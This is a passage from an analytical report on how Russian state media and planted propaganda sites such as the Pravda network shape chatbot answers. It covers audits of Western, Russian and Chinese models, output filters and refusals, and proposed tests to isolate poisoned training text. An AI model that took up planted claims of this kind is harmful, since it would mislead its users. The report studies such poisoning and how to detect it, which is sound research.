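Mistral: 71% × 48% ≈ 34%

One question was whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, which it had not. Claude attributed the claim to Russia's defence ministry and said it could find no independent confirmation. GDI asked Mistral eight times, and the answers ranged from a statement that there was no evidence for the claim to an unqualified statement that Russia controlled the village.

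The gap between the models may come more from how they treat their sources than from what they find, because Claude read more high-risk Russian sites than Mistral did. An Estonian benchmark that tests models without web search supports this explanation. Claude models came top and Mistral's were in the bottom third, according to The Decoder's *How easily can Russian propaganda fool AI models?* The judge in that test was a Claude model, although human specialists had checked its judgements.

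*AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (Nilsson-Julien, 2026) reports that the British think tank Demos tested five models with even stranger claims, including one that Ukraine was putting the bodies of dead soldiers into meat products. Demos took 50 narratives from the Foundation to Battle Injustice (R-FBI), a fake human rights organisation founded by Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late head of the Wagner mercenary group, and questioned the models in English, French and German. The models endorsed the claims or treated them as a legitimate side of a debate in 16.6% of answers, and rejected them in 52%. Most of the remaining answers discussed the subject without telling the user that the source was under sanctions. OpenAI replied that Demos had tested a retired model available only to developers, so the result is a poor guide to what ChatGPT's users see.

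Greene and Shapiro published the largest audit in December 2026. Their software drew its 6,000 questions partly from Kremlin propaganda and partly from ordinary news about Ukraine, and collected nearly 90,000 responses, about three per question from each of the five models. Few responses agreed with a Kremlin narrative. Some gave the Kremlin's view of an event, but more than half of those responses also cast doubt on it. *Systematic Evaluation of Nation-State Propaganda in LLM Outputs* counts such answers separately from agreement, which avoids the main fault in NewsGuard's scoring.

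### Audits of sources

Other researchers have counted the sites that chatbots cite, whether or not the answers were correct. Maristany de las Casas (2025), in *Talking points*, an investigation for ISD, asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek about five aspects of the war in Ukraine. Each had a neutral question, a biased one and a "malicious" one that demanded sources for a fixed opinion. With five languages, that made

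5 topics × 3 questions × 4 chatbots × 5 languages = 300 responses.

Russian state-attributed sources, a category that includes covert sites as well as RT and Sputnik, appeared in 18% of the chatbots' answers. The rate was 11% for neutral questions and 24% for malicious ones. Only two links in the test led to the Pravda network.

The languages were English, French, German, Italian and Spanish, and the choice among them made little difference. Russian made a very large difference when Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues, at a NATO-accredited research centre in Riga, collected 18,263 responses about Latvia's 2026 parliamentary election from Claude, Gemini, OpenAI's search and Google's AI Overviews. The assistants cited hostile-state sources in 34.6% of Russian answers, 9.8% of English answers and 4.0% of Latvian answers. For Russian-language questions about that year's Swedish election, the rate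 was 20.9%. Latvia's own Russian-language media may account for some of the gap between the two countries, but an assistant answering in Russian evidently draws on different pages whichever country's election the user asks about.

The 34.6% figure in the Latvian study measures how often assistants cited hostile sources, not how often they made false claims. The answers were generally factual, and even citing TASS for the date of a speech counts towards the figure. The Pravda network supplied only 1% of the hostile citations, and most of the rest went to open Russian state media and institutions. These sources were also most common on well-documented topics, the opposite of what one would expect if voids were the cause. Voids seem to explain why chatbots repeat obscure falsehoods and cite Pravda, but they don't explain why chatbots cite TASS. That probably has more to do with how much free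 Russian-language news comes from the state.

### Why the figures differ

| Audit | Questions | What it counted | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | 15 false claims, a third of prompts hostile | Repeats the claim, even with a caution | 34% |
| *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, October 2025 | 13 plain yes-or-no questions | Supports the claim | 5% |
| Maristany de las Casas, October 2025 | War in Ukraine, neutral to malicious | Cites a Russian state-attributed source | 18% |
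| Nilsson-Julien, July 2026 (Demos) | 50 claims from one fake organisation | Endorses the claim or treats it as legitimate | 17% |
| GDI, October 2026 | Topics chosen because they were voids | Repeats the claim, even to dispute it | 70–71% |
| GDI, same answers | The same | Presents the claim as true | 20–34% |
| Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues, November 2026 | Latvian election | Cites a hostile-state source | 4–35%, by language |
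| Greene and Shapiro, December 2026 | 6,000 questions from propaganda and news | Agrees with a Kremlin narrative | Under 10% |

Greene and Shapiro think earlier audits overstated the problem mainly because they were too small. Size can't explain the gap between their result and GDI's. If GDI asked every question eight times, as it did with Volnoye, its 128 answers per model came from just 16 questions. Treating those as 16 independent observations gives a margin of error of

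1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 16) ≈ 22 percentage points,

and 70% minus 22 points is still far above 10%.

The choice of questions matters more. GDI asked only about subjects that lacked reliable coverage, whereas much of the propaganda that Greene and Shapiro sampled was presumably about subjects that Western media had covered heavily. The definition matters almost as much, because counting only claims presented as true cuts GDI's figure by at least half. The results are compatible if chatbots handle most Kremlin claims well but do badly on subjects that lack reliable coverage. AI companies don't publish data on how often users ask about such subjects, so these rates can't be used to estimate how much planted text people read.

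### What retrieved state media do to an answer

Auditors of a commercial chatbot can't control which pages the chatbot reads, so they can't tell what any one page contributed to an answer. Li and colleagues controlled what models read in an experiment on disputed territories such as Crimea. They asked each model which country a territory belonged to, using 720 questions about 251 territories in the languages of the countries that claim them. Before answering, the model received articles from the team's state media collection, either from the outlets' English editions, which mainly address foreigners, or from their editions in other languages, which mainly address people at home.

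In one version, the model saw articles only from the country whose language the question was in, so a question in Russian came with articles from Russian state media. The team measured how much more often answers matched Wikipedia in the language of the country that controls the territory than in the other claimants' languages. With English-language articles, they matched more than twice as often for two of the four models. The gap was smaller with articles in the countries' own languages. Mixing articles from all the claimants made the answers more consistent across languages, but they then matched Wikipedia least often.

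Retrieving state media made chatbots' answers match Wikipedia less in eight of 16 settings and more in two. Retrieving Wikipedia articles instead made the answers match more in seven of eight settings, which is expected because Wikipedia was also the standard for correct answers.

The difference between English and native-language articles counts somewhat against the redundancy view, because the articles written for foreigners pulled answers further apart than those written for people at home. Li and colleagues can't tell whether the English articles are more slanted or the models give more weight to English. The models were also old by the standards of late 2026, since GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Command-R and Llama 3.1 8B all date from 2024. A newer model might detect that all its sources belonged to one government, as Claude Sonnet 5 did with Volnoye.

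### Russian and Chinese assistants

Outsiders know much less about the search indexes behind Russian and Chinese assistants. Yandex's Alice presumably uses Yandex's own search index. It is less clear what Sber's GigaChat searches, and nobody seems to have counted how often either assistant cites planted sites.

The best evidence about an allied model comes from DeepSeek, the only Chinese chatbot in Maristany de las Casas's test. It cited Russian state-attributed sources 13 times, and two of its answers contained four such sources each. The sources included RT, Sputnik, R-FBI and the Strategic Culture Foundation, an outlet linked to Russia's foreign intelligence service. This is a documented case of blowback, but the researchers asked in European languages through connections in Europe, and a user in China who asks in Chinese may get quite different pages. They also recorded only which sources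 DeepSeek cited, not whether it would have answered differently without them.

Most retrieved propaganda would probably make little difference to a Russian assistant. A user who asks Alice about Volnoye can get the defence ministry's claim directly from TASS, so p₀, the rate without any planted text, is already high.

Planted text could matter more when Russian media have ignored a story, as may have happened with the invented phone call between Zelenskyy and the Belgian prime minister. Russian censorship seems likely to have left Yandex's index with less independent reporting than Google's. If so, Alice will find little on some subjects that are well covered for ChatGPT, and could miss a rebuttal published in a Belgian newspaper.

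### Blocking sites when a user asks

Retrieval is the easiest route to close, because an operator can block a site the same day, and some already seem to do so. Greene and Shapiro found that Gemini does not cite Kremlin domains. Gemini was also the "cleanest" of five chatbots in a small test by Latvian journalists, Re:Baltica's *Experiment* (2025). It did cite R-FBI in the Demos study, but that study used an older model. Reporters Without Borders asked six chatbots for news from RT, Sputnik and other outlets under EU sanctions. Three supplied full summaries with links, sometimes after reading pages that mentioned the sanctions (Poukhli, *AI chatbots serve up content from Russia’s sanctioned state-run outlets, RSF finds*, 2026). The Insider's *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok bypass EU restrictions on Russian state propaganda* (2026) names the three in its headline. The variation suggests that blocking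 depends largely on whether an operator chooses to do it.

Excluding a site from a chatbot's searches doesn't necessarily keep its claims out of the answers. GDI compared 34 matched pairs of Claude's answers, with and without a list of 191 sites to exclude. The sites appeared in the search results for 30 of the 34 answers without the list, but for only one with it. Yet 10 answers agreed with the planted claim in one condition and 13 in the other, a difference too small to mean anything. This is the closest anyone has come to measuring p₁ − p₀ for retrieval, and it shows no clear effect, though a sample of 34 could easily miss a modest one.

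Copies on other sites are one likely reason. When ISD asked ChatGPT in Italian, Spanish and German for a list of Ukrainian war crimes, it cited an RT article each time, reposted on an obscure Azerbaijani site. Blocking RT's own address would not have blocked that copy. NewsGuard adds that the Pravda network keeps opening new domains and that its stories remain available from the outlets it copies.

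An operator can also check the claims themselves. In NewsGuard's *Two Data Filters Appear Able to Protect LLMs from Russian Infection*, leading chatbots repeated false claims 20% of the time, while a model using NewsGuard's data repeated none. NewsGuard ran the test itself and sells this kind of data. Such a filter also can't catch a claim that nobody has yet identified as false.

A Russian operator could easily block the Pravda network's 40 or so Russian-language sites. Those sites copy state news agencies, which no Russian assistant is likely to exclude, so the block would change Alice's answers mainly on stories the agencies never carried.

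## What Russian and Chinese models say about disputed claims, and why

When asked in Russian, Yandex's assistant Alice repeats most of the Kremlin claims about the war in Ukraine that auditors have tested. Chinese models repeat far fewer. These audits show how often a model repeats a claim (p₁), but nobody has measured how often a Russian or Chinese model would repeat it without planted text (p₀).

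### Alice and the answer that disappeared

In January 2026, Policy Genome, a project founded by the Ukrainian technology policy specialist Ihor Samokhodskyi, published the most quoted audit of a Russian chatbot. The EU-funded study tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, DeepSeek and Alice with seven questions in English, Ukrainian and Russian (Samokhodskyi, 2026, *The AI lens of cognitive warfare*). The questions included who provoked the war, whether Ukraine staged the massacre of civilians in Bucha, and whether it had secret bioweapons laboratories.

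In Russian, Alice endorsed Kremlin propaganda in 86% of its answers and never refused, but in English it refused to answer 86% of the questions. In Ukrainian it mostly either refused or gave pro-Kremlin answers, as Nilsson-Julien reports in *Russia's war in Ukraine*. The four Western chatbots answered 86% to 95% of the questions correctly and endorsed no propaganda, though they sometimes treated established facts as matters of perspective.

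According to Samokhodskyi, DeepSeek answered accurately in English and Ukrainian, but 29% of its Russian answers used Kremlin terms. It called Ukraine's 2014 revolution a "coup" and the invasion a "special military operation". Nilsson-Julien adds that another 14% of the Russian answers contained misleading facts.

These percentages look more precise than they are. With seven questions in each language, they stand for very few answers:

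6 ÷ 7 ≈ 86%

2 ÷ 7 ≈ 29%

1 ÷ 7 ≈ 14%

If the seven questions were a random sample of Kremlin claims, the 95% confidence interval for Alice's true rate in Russian would run from 42% to almost 100%, and DeepSeek's from 4% to 71%. The difference between Alice's Russian and English answers is still much too large to be luck. DeepSeek's is less certain. Suppose that two of its 21 answers were going to contain Kremlin terms whatever the language. The chance that both would be among the seven Russian ones is

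7/21 × 6/20 = 10%.

A screen recording from the audit shows Samokhodskyi asking Alice in English whether the Bucha massacre was staged. Alice wrote that Russian forces were responsible, but seconds later a refusal replaced the answer. The refusal ended with the words "It's better to stay silent," according to *Censored AI*, a polemical article from the civil resistance group Res Publica.

Outsiders rarely see an output filter this directly, because most filters act before the user sees anything. The recording suggests that the model behind the English version had not learned to deny the massacre, and that a separate check removed its first answer. This seems to conflict with Samokhodskyi's conclusion, in *I tested Russia's AI*, an opinion piece for the Kyiv Independent, that Alice has been "trained to lie". When the question came in Russian, however, Alice claimed that the massacre was staged,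 and a filter that substitutes refusals can't explain that answer.

The recording is also weak evidence against blowback. Russia has spread the claim about Bucha widely in English, so if planted English text had shaped Alice's model, one might expect the effect to show in its answer to this question. However, this is a single answer, and the audit wasn't designed to explain it. Samokhodskyi's method page, *Auditing AI in the Age of Conflict and Propaganda*, describes the aim as "not to prove intent or infer causality", a limit the opinion piece ignores.

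### Refusals and a quick correction

Researchers at Ghent University ran a far larger test of Russian models, although it covered political figures rather than disputed claims. For *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025), Noels, Bied and colleagues asked 14 models, most from 2024, to describe 2,371 political figures in up to six languages, and analysed 156,486 responses. The models refused 3.3% of the time overall, but GigaChat and YandexGPT refused far more often in Russian, and most often about people born in Russia. DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen refused more questions about Chinese figures than about others.

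The team sorted the refusals by how the developer had probably produced them. An error message, or a stock text given in reply to many different questions, suggests a filter outside the model. A refusal worded differently each time more likely comes from post-training. GigaChat and YandexGPT both gave stock refusals, which fits what Samokhodskyi recorded about a year later. YandexGPT also gave many refusals with varied wording, so Yandex may have been using both methods. Some of these may not have been deliberate, since the team also counted as refusals answers in which a model said it didn't know the person.

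Noels and colleagues also looked for omissions. They counted it as "soft censorship" when a model left out something that at least 80% of the models mentioned, such as a crime a politician had committed. Baidu's Wenxiaoyan seldom refused to discuss Chinese figures but left out a lot about them. YandexGPT also had a high rate of omissions, but so did Claude, and all three gave shorter answers than average, so this measure is less informative than the refusals.

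The two studies' results for Yandex seem to conflict. YandexGPT refused most often in Russian, but Alice answered all seven of Policy Genome's questions in that language. The studies tested different products on different subjects, and Yandex may also have changed its policy. Res Publica recounts that in May 2024 Dmitry Medvedev, deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, called Yandex's model "a terrible coward" for avoiding sensitive questions. Another official complained that Alice was ashamed to say what had happened in Bucha. Alexander Krainov, who directs Yandex's AI development, defended avoiding such questions, saying a bad answer would probably get the service banned. Less than two years later, Alice was giving the official answer in Russian.

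Yandex has kept the older approach for some subjects. Meduza's *Ethics abroad, control at home* (2026), an interview with the researcher Anna Ryzhova, reports that Alice and GigaChat both refuse even innocent questions about Vladimir Putin. This makes commercial sense because the state has supplied an official answer about Bucha, while any answer about the president could cause trouble for the companies. Planted text would not produce these refusals, since Russia publishes plenty of praise for Putin.

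In August 2025, the pro-war blogger Ivan Dymov asked GigaChat for objective, independent media in Russian, and the chatbot suggested several outlets that the authorities had labelled "foreign agents" or banned as "undesirable organisations". One was Meduza, which covered the episode in *‘Commitment to providing facts without bias’*, a headline that quotes GigaChat's description of the outlet. An RT employee who asked for bloggers to follow got a list that included Alexei Navalny, the opposition leader who had died in prison the year before. About a day after the news site The Bell reported on these answers, GigaChat was recommending the state agencies TASS and RIA Novosti instead.

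Nobody can pretrain a large model in a day, so Sber more likely changed a filter, the instructions that accompany each question, or the pages that the chatbot could retrieve. Some of the original answers linked to Ruwiki, the Russian copy of Wikipedia, so retrieval was already involved. The episode is some evidence against the redundancy view, because GigaChat had not learned the state's position on this subject from its training data. One reason may be that much of that data was in English. Developers had to step in, and presumably they do so mainly for questions that someone has complained about.

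### Chinese models and Russia's war

The Institute of the Estonian Language's 2026 benchmark tested 60 models on 75 questions about 14 Kremlin narratives, in three languages and in neutral, biased and manipulative wordings. Claude models came first. Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus also finished near the top, according to The Decoder, which suggests that its pretraining had not instilled many Kremlin claims or that Alibaba's post-training had suppressed them. This result matters in Russia as well as China because several Russian developers have built on Qwen's weights.

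The Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service is much more critical of DeepSeek. Its *Chinese artificial intelligence distorts perceptions* describes a question about Russia's attack on Ukraine that didn't mention China, yet about 80% of DeepSeek's answer consisted of official Chinese talking points, such as Beijing's support for dialogue. Asked about Bucha, DeepSeek described international concern about civilian deaths and then praised China's commitment to peace. It declined to answer when asked directly whether Russia had committed crimes there. In an answer about the Donbas, it wrote "we believe" when setting out China's position, which the service takes as a sign that the text came from government statements.

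The two Estonian assessments conflict less than they seem to. Qwen and DeepSeek come from different companies, so one could be better than the other. The benchmark gives its lowest score to answers that repeat Russian talking points, while the intelligence service was looking for omissions and Chinese talking points. An answer about Bucha that calls for peaceful dialogue is evasive, but it doesn't claim that Ukraine staged the killings. The service doesn't report how many questions it asked, so its examples show what DeepSeek can produce but not how often it does so.

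Neither assessment found much text planted by Russia in a Chinese model. The intelligence service found mostly Beijing's own position, and there is direct evidence that developers put some of that in deliberately. Sarah Cook, writing for CEPA, a Washington think tank, describes a study funded by the Swedish Psychological Defence Agency in which researchers prompted Chinese models to reveal their reasoning. Qwen's reasoning contained an instruction to keep answers about China "positive and constructive". A model can invent such instructions, but this one matches what Chinese regulators require. The researchers also tested models that other companies had built on Chinese ones and found traces of the controls in several languages, including Russian. A Russian company that starts with Qwen's weights may therefore inherit some of Beijing's preferences as well as the effects of Alibaba's training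 data.

### The same pattern in American models

A state's media can affect a model even when the model's developer has no reason to please that state. The best evidence is in the last three of the six studies by Waight and colleagues, which tested American models in different languages.

Study 4 put the same political questions to GPT-3.5 in Chinese and English. Nine research assistants compared pairs of answers, translated into the same language, without knowing which language each was originally in. For questions about China, they judged the answer to the Chinese prompt more favourable to the government 75.3% of the time. For questions about other subjects the figure was about 50%, so the model wasn't more positive in Chinese in general.

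The team repeated the comparison with four commercial models and an AI judge. The difference was stronger in larger models. The answer to the Chinese prompt was more favourable to China in 68.8% of comparisons for Claude Sonnet and 88.2% for the larger Claude Opus. Chinese prompts also produced more favourable answers about Russia and North Korea in 53.5% to 77.8% of comparisons, depending on the model and country. Answers about Britain and the United States showed no clear pattern.

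OpenAI and Anthropic are unlikely to have trained their models to be kinder to Russia in Chinese, so the difference probably comes from the Chinese text in their training data. Much of that text presumably comes from Chinese media with their own reasons to be friendly to Russia. A Chinese model could pick up a pro-Russian slant from the same kind of text, even if its training data included nothing that Russia planted.

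Study 5 checked whether the pattern holds for questions people really ask. The team took questions mentioning Xi Jinping or the Communist Party from a collection of ChatGPT conversations and from two Chinese question-and-answer sites. All the models again gave more favourable answers in Chinese.

For study 6, the team chose 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of a language, such as Turkmenistan, Vietnam and Norway. They asked about 134 questions per country, in the local language and in English, and compared the answers with each country's press freedom score. Where the press was less free, answers in the local language were more favourable to the government than answers in English. In the countries with the freest press, local-language answers were about as favourable as English ones or slightly more critical. The pattern remained when the team replaced English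 with Chinese or Spanish.

The 37 countries do not include Russia, China or Belarus, so applying the result to Russian requires some extrapolation. The result is also a correlation, and countries with little press freedom differ from Norway in many other ways. Waight and colleagues accept that each of their six studies has other possible explanations, so they rely on the combined evidence, including the experiment in which extra training on state media changed a model's answers.

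Other researchers have found similar differences. Chupilkin (2026), in *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models*, had three recent American models score 20 statements about the war in Ukraine. Each model scored each statement ten times in each of 112 languages, and the language of the question changed the scores. Ahmed and Knockel (2024), cited by Noels and colleagues, found that Western models avoided topics banned in China when the question was in the simplified Chinese characters used in mainland China, but not when it was in the traditional characters used in Taiwan.

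One comparison gives a rough idea of how much a Chinese developer adds. *Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment) in DeepSeek-R1* (2025) found that DeepSeek-R1 gave about 1.5 times as many propagandistic answers in Chinese as OpenAI's o3-mini-high. If the OpenAI model's rate is what any model would pick up from Chinese text, then

1 ÷ 1.5 ≈ 67%

of R1's propaganda needs no special explanation. The remaining third could come from post-training or from different training data. In English both models produced almost none, with one such answer in 1,200 for R1 and two for o3-mini-high.

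### Five possible causes

At least five things could make a Russian or Chinese chatbot repeat a Kremlin claim or refuse to discuss it. More than one can apply at once, so evidence for one doesn't rule out the others.

| Possible cause | Observation that fits it well | Observation it can't explain alone |
|---|---|---|
| Output filter | Alice's overwritten answer on Bucha | Alice's false answers in Russian |
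| Post-training or hidden instructions | Chinese talking points in DeepSeek's answers | American models' kinder answers about China in Chinese |
| Domestic media in the training data | The 37-country comparison | GigaChat's recommendation of banned outlets |
| Retrieval | GigaChat's links to Ruwiki | Differences between languages in models without search |
| Planted text | DeepSeek's worse answers about Taiwan in English | Alice's refusals to discuss Putin |

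*Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that DeepSeek gave worse answers about Taiwan's sovereignty in English than in Chinese. Domestic media should have the opposite effect, because most of what Beijing publishes for its own citizens is in Chinese. Beijing's English-language outlets, such as CGTN and *China Daily*, are written for foreigners, so it would be blowback if their content reached a Chinese model through its training data. The paper instead suggests that DeepSeek's developers may have used such material on purpose or adjusted the English answers to match it, but acknowledges that it can't prove this. The result is hard to reconcile with R1's nearly clean record in English, although the two studies asked different questions.

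DeepSeek's Russian answers in the Policy Genome audit show how the causes overlap. A Chinese company has little reason to train its model to write "special military operation" in Russian but not in English, so post-training is an unlikely cause. The phrase more probably came from Russian text, either in training or through a search. But Russian state media use the phrase constantly, and the Pravda network's Russian-language sites copy them, so DeepSeek would very likely have learned it even without the network.

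Alice's Russian answers are even harder to attribute. Yandex trains on a web full of state media, ranks pages under Russian law and has been under public pressure to give patriotic answers. Any of these alone could make Alice claim that Bucha was staged. Planted text could also have contributed, but the audit's results would be the same if it hadn't.

Better statistics wouldn't solve this problem, because the planted text and the domestic text mostly make the same claims. The Global Disinformation Index (2026) reports that the Estonian group Propastop examined 1,799 articles from the Pravda network's site for Estonia and found no original material.

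More sophisticated measures of propaganda have the same difficulty. Shabat, Guy and Radinsky's *Propaganda Signals in LLMs* compares models' accounts of events in the war with Russian and Ukrainian texts from news outlets and Telegram. This can show that a model's account is closer to the Russian version, but the Pravda network copies from both news outlets and Telegram, so a model that had learned from the network would score about the same as one that had learned from the originals.

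### Tests that could isolate planted text

The most promising test would use claims that appeared only on planted sites. Researchers would search Russian news archives and Telegram for each claim and discard any that had appeared there independently. This would rule out most of the Pravda network's output. CopyCop writes its own stories, so it should supply more usable claims, at least among the stories that Russian media never picked up.

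Even then, a model's agreement with such a claim wouldn't prove that the model had seen it. A model that Sber or Yandex had trained to favour the Kremlin might agree with any plausible accusation against Ukraine. Researchers could allow for this by also asking about similar accusations that they had invented and nobody had published. The rate of agreement with these would estimate p₀. If a model agreed with 30% of the planted claims and 28% of the invented ones, the planted text would have added about two percentage points. GDI's audit of data voids came close to this test, but it included no Russian or Chinese model and wasn't limited to claims that Russian state media had ignored.

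Researchers would need to run the model on their own computers, without search or any filter that the company applies to its public chatbot. They could do this with the published base version of GigaChat 3.5, but not with Alice unless Yandex releases the model behind it.

Researchers could also trace planted text by its characteristic mistakes. The Pravda network's French site, for example, called the minister Catherine Colonna "The Column", which no French newspaper would have done. The phrase-completion test that Waight and colleagues used for state media would work here too. Researchers would collect mistranslated phrases from the network, check that they appear nowhere else in Common Crawl, and measure how often a base model completes them. They would also need to test equally odd phrases that can't have been in the model's training data, to measure how often it completes one correctly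 by chance.

This would be very good evidence that the training data included the planted pages themselves, and not only the articles they copied, but it wouldn't show that the pages had changed any answers. Searching for these errors would also miss a lot, because Sber now rewrites much of its training text with language models, which would correct the mistakes while keeping the claims. Other websites that use the same translation software might make the same errors, so even a phrase that seems unique needs careful checking.

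Finally, researchers could compare versions of a model from before and after a campaign. Almost all the archived pages from the English Pravda site date from after November 2024, so a model with a training cutoff in 2024 could have learned very little from that site. A simple comparison of the two versions would be misleading, because developers change much else between releases. A better estimate subtracts the change on similar claims that nobody planted:

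effect ≈ (planted claims after − planted claims before) − (other claims after − other claims before)

Suppose that agreement with planted claims rises from 4% to 15%, and agreement with the other claims rises from 4% to 9%. The estimated effect is 11 − 5 = 6 percentage points. This estimate is valid only if agreement with both sets of claims would otherwise have changed by the same amount, which is a strong assumption if the developer has also retrained the model to be more patriotic. The Estonian benchmark would be a convenient starting point because the Institute of the Estonian Language's open-data leaderboard, *Keelemudelite mõõdupuu*, lists each model's release date and scores. But the benchmark's 14 narratives are well-known Kremlin themes, so obscure planted claims would have to be added.

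All these tests need many more questions than Policy Genome asked. To have an 80% chance of detecting an increase from 5% to 10% between two versions of a model, at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.90) ÷ 0.05² ≈ 430

independent answers from each version. Subtracting the change on unplanted claims adds more random variation, so the full comparison would need more still. Asking seven questions 60 times each would not be a substitute, because a model tends to give similar answers when someone repeats a question.

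## Whether the poisoning state is harmed

Suppose one of these tests showed that planted text had made a Russian model repeat a false claim more often. Whether that harms Russia depends on who relies on the answer. The Kremlin may be glad if a schoolteacher believes that Ukraine staged the Bucha massacre, but not if a general believes a false report about the front line. For each group of users, the harm to the state is roughly

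harm = N × (p₁ − p₀) × c,

where N is the number of answers on the subject that the group relies on, and c is the cost to the state of each false one. If the state wants the group to believe the claim, c is negative and the harm is really a benefit. For example, if planted text raises the rate by two percentage points and military analysts rely on 1,000 answers, they get

1,000 × 0.02 = 20

extra false ones. The size of c is guesswork, but its sign is often fairly clear.

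### The answer that officials want

At a forum in May 2024, Valery Fadeyev, head of Russia's Presidential Human Rights Council, asked why two Russian chatbots, Yandex's Alice and VKontakte's Marusia, refused to discuss Bucha or the legal status of Donetsk and Luhansk. According to The Moscow Times' *Russia's Human Rights Chief Slams Chatbots for Dodging Ukraine War Questions*, he had expected harsh Western propaganda from ChatGPT but found that it gave both sides' opinions. Igor Ashmanov, another council member, said that "the child should have one answer" and objected to telling children that one source blames the Russians for Bucha while another calls it a fake.

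By Ashmanov's standard, a model that repeats the Kremlin's claims is working properly, and planted text that teaches it to do so is useful training data. Dmitry Medvedev seemed to apply a similar standard when he complained that Yandex's chatbot was a coward. Yandex's Alexander Krainov, however, feared a ban if Alice answered badly, so a planted claim that departed from the official line could hurt the company even if it didn't harm the state.

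These complaints are good evidence of what some officials want public chatbots to tell ordinary Russians, but much weaker evidence of what officials want from the tools they use themselves.

### Whether foreign and domestic messages conflict

If Russia told foreigners one thing and its own citizens another, a Russian model could learn both versions, which would make it harder for the model to give one answer. Li and colleagues provide some evidence on whether Russia does this. They extracted factual statements from 215,984 English-language articles and 31,000 Russian-language articles by Russian state media, then grouped the statements by topic.

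The English articles cover international affairs, such as Edward Snowden's asylum and the Libyan civil war, while the Russian ones give more attention to Vladimir Putin, Moscow's mayor and the central bank. But on Crimea, which the team examined closely, Russian outlets give nearly the same message in both languages. They report that about 97% of voters chose to join Russia in 2014, cover the construction milestones of the bridge to the peninsula, and associate the Mejlis, the Crimean Tatars' representative body, with extremism. The two sets of articles come from almost entirely different websites. For example, RT supplied 105,579 of the English articles and none of the Russian ones.

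Li and colleagues designed the study to compare Russia with Ukraine, so they didn't measure how much Russia's two sets of articles differ from each other. Moscow is also especially unlikely to vary its line on Crimea. Still, the comparison doesn't support the idea that Russia's open media contradict themselves across languages. Training a model on both sets would add information about Libya without introducing conflicting accounts of Crimea.

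Covert sites are more likely to cause contradictions. A fake American newspaper is more convincing if it doesn't sound like TASS, and a site that slanders an Armenian politician may publish things that Russian diplomats would deny. No one seems to have compared such sites systematically with Russian domestic news.

### Officials and soldiers who need true answers

The clearest potential harm is to people who make decisions for the state. Recorded Future's *Artificial Eyes*, a 2025 report on generative AI in Chinese military intelligence, describes two ways the People's Liberation Army could lose objectivity. Its analysts might use models built to conform to Communist Party ideology, or models trained on biased intelligence reports. Neither requires text planted abroad, although such text could make the bias worse.

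In GDI's audit, Mistral's model sometimes repeated the false claim that Russia had taken the village of Volnoye. This claim could hurt Russia itself, since a Russian supply officer who believed it could send a convoy into Ukrainian fire. However, a Russian model could also learn the claim from domestic news, and the officer should have a better source than a chatbot.

Armies have sources other than news articles. The Jamestown Foundation's *PRC's Adaptation of Open-Source LLM for Military and Security Purposes* describes Chinese plans for AI that combines satellite feeds, cyber intelligence and intercepted communications. Planted news articles don't alter a satellite image, though they could affect how a model trained on the web interprets one.

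Officials can also avoid domestic models. Dubow (2024), in *Embarrassingly for the Kremlin, Russian AI Isn't Good Enough for Its Own Disinformation*, points out that Russian propagandists were using OpenAI's models even for text in Russian. According to *China Uses US AI Models to Enhance Military Capabilities* (2026), an entry in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents, Chinese military researchers trained local systems on the outputs of foreign models. This might keep some of China's domestic propaganda out of those systems, but text that China had planted for American models could then reach them through distillation.

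### Bad translations and general quality

Planted text could also do harm simply by being badly written. A model that trained on enough of the Pravda network's unchecked translations might write worse or know less. For Russian, the quantities are far too small. Li and colleagues' source data contain 699 million Russian pages, so adding 40,000 planted ones, the number that DFRLab found from the English Pravda site, would make little difference:

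| Language | Pages in the filtered data | 40,000 pages as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Russian | 699 million | 0.006% |
| Belarusian | 2.1 million | 1.9% |
| Māori | 167,000 | 24% |

The Māori figure is an extreme illustration, since the network's Māori site probably has far fewer archived pages and filters would remove some of them. But so little other Māori text exists that even a few thousand bad pages could matter. That would harm Māori speakers in New Zealand without harming Russia.

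### The authoritarian data problem

Some political scientists think that autocracies damage their own AI in a more fundamental way. "Spirals of Delusion", by Farrell and colleagues, disputes the popular view that AI favours dictators because they can collect so much data. An autocrat's data are often bad, because officials manipulate the statistics their careers depend on, a practice that *Juking the Stats* examines in China, and because citizens hide their opinions. A model trained on such data reflects the ruler's beliefs back to him, and there are few critics or opposition parties to point out the error. In *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be*, Farrell (2023) later described the article's arguments as "plausibility claims" and credited Eddie Yang with the first serious test.

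Yang took 10 million posts from the Chinese social network Weibo and scored them with a model that a Chinese social media company had used to detect politically sensitive content. In Yang's experiment, AI became less accurate at censorship as repression increased, especially during political crises. Repression leaves a model few examples of dissent to learn from, so it doesn't recognise dissent that suddenly appears. More data of the same kind barely helped, but adding uncensored Chinese-language posts from Twitter improved accuracy considerably.

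Nathan Law, a Hong Kong democracy activist, is more skeptical of this remedy in *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (2026). He cites research finding that imported data don't make up for the bias in domestic data. Weibo users get around censors with puns and homophones, which people writing on foreign platforms don't need. The two accounts are compatible if foreign data help without solving the problem. Law advises Chinese people to write plainly on Western platforms so that the government collects fewer examples of coded speech.

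Most of this argument is about missing text, but it also bears on planted text. Farrell says authoritarian governments have a "hidden dependency" on freer countries to produce accurate information, so a state that fills the foreign web with falsehoods is spoiling a source that its own AI may need. For instance, if Beijing ran large numbers of fake Chinese-language accounts on X, it would pollute the kind of data that helped Yang's model most. This is a plausible way for planting to backfire, but Yang didn't test it.

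Farrell, Newman and Wallace noted that Western governments might be tempted to seed autocracies' social media with misinformation, but advised against it, partly because the bad data could leak back into democracies.

### Replies to the argument

One reply is that autocracies don't need very good information to survive. Another reader of Farrell's post pointed out that the Chinese Communist Party has ruled since 1949 with the help of informants and reports from local officials. This is a fair objection to predictions of collapse, but a government can survive for decades while making serious mistakes.

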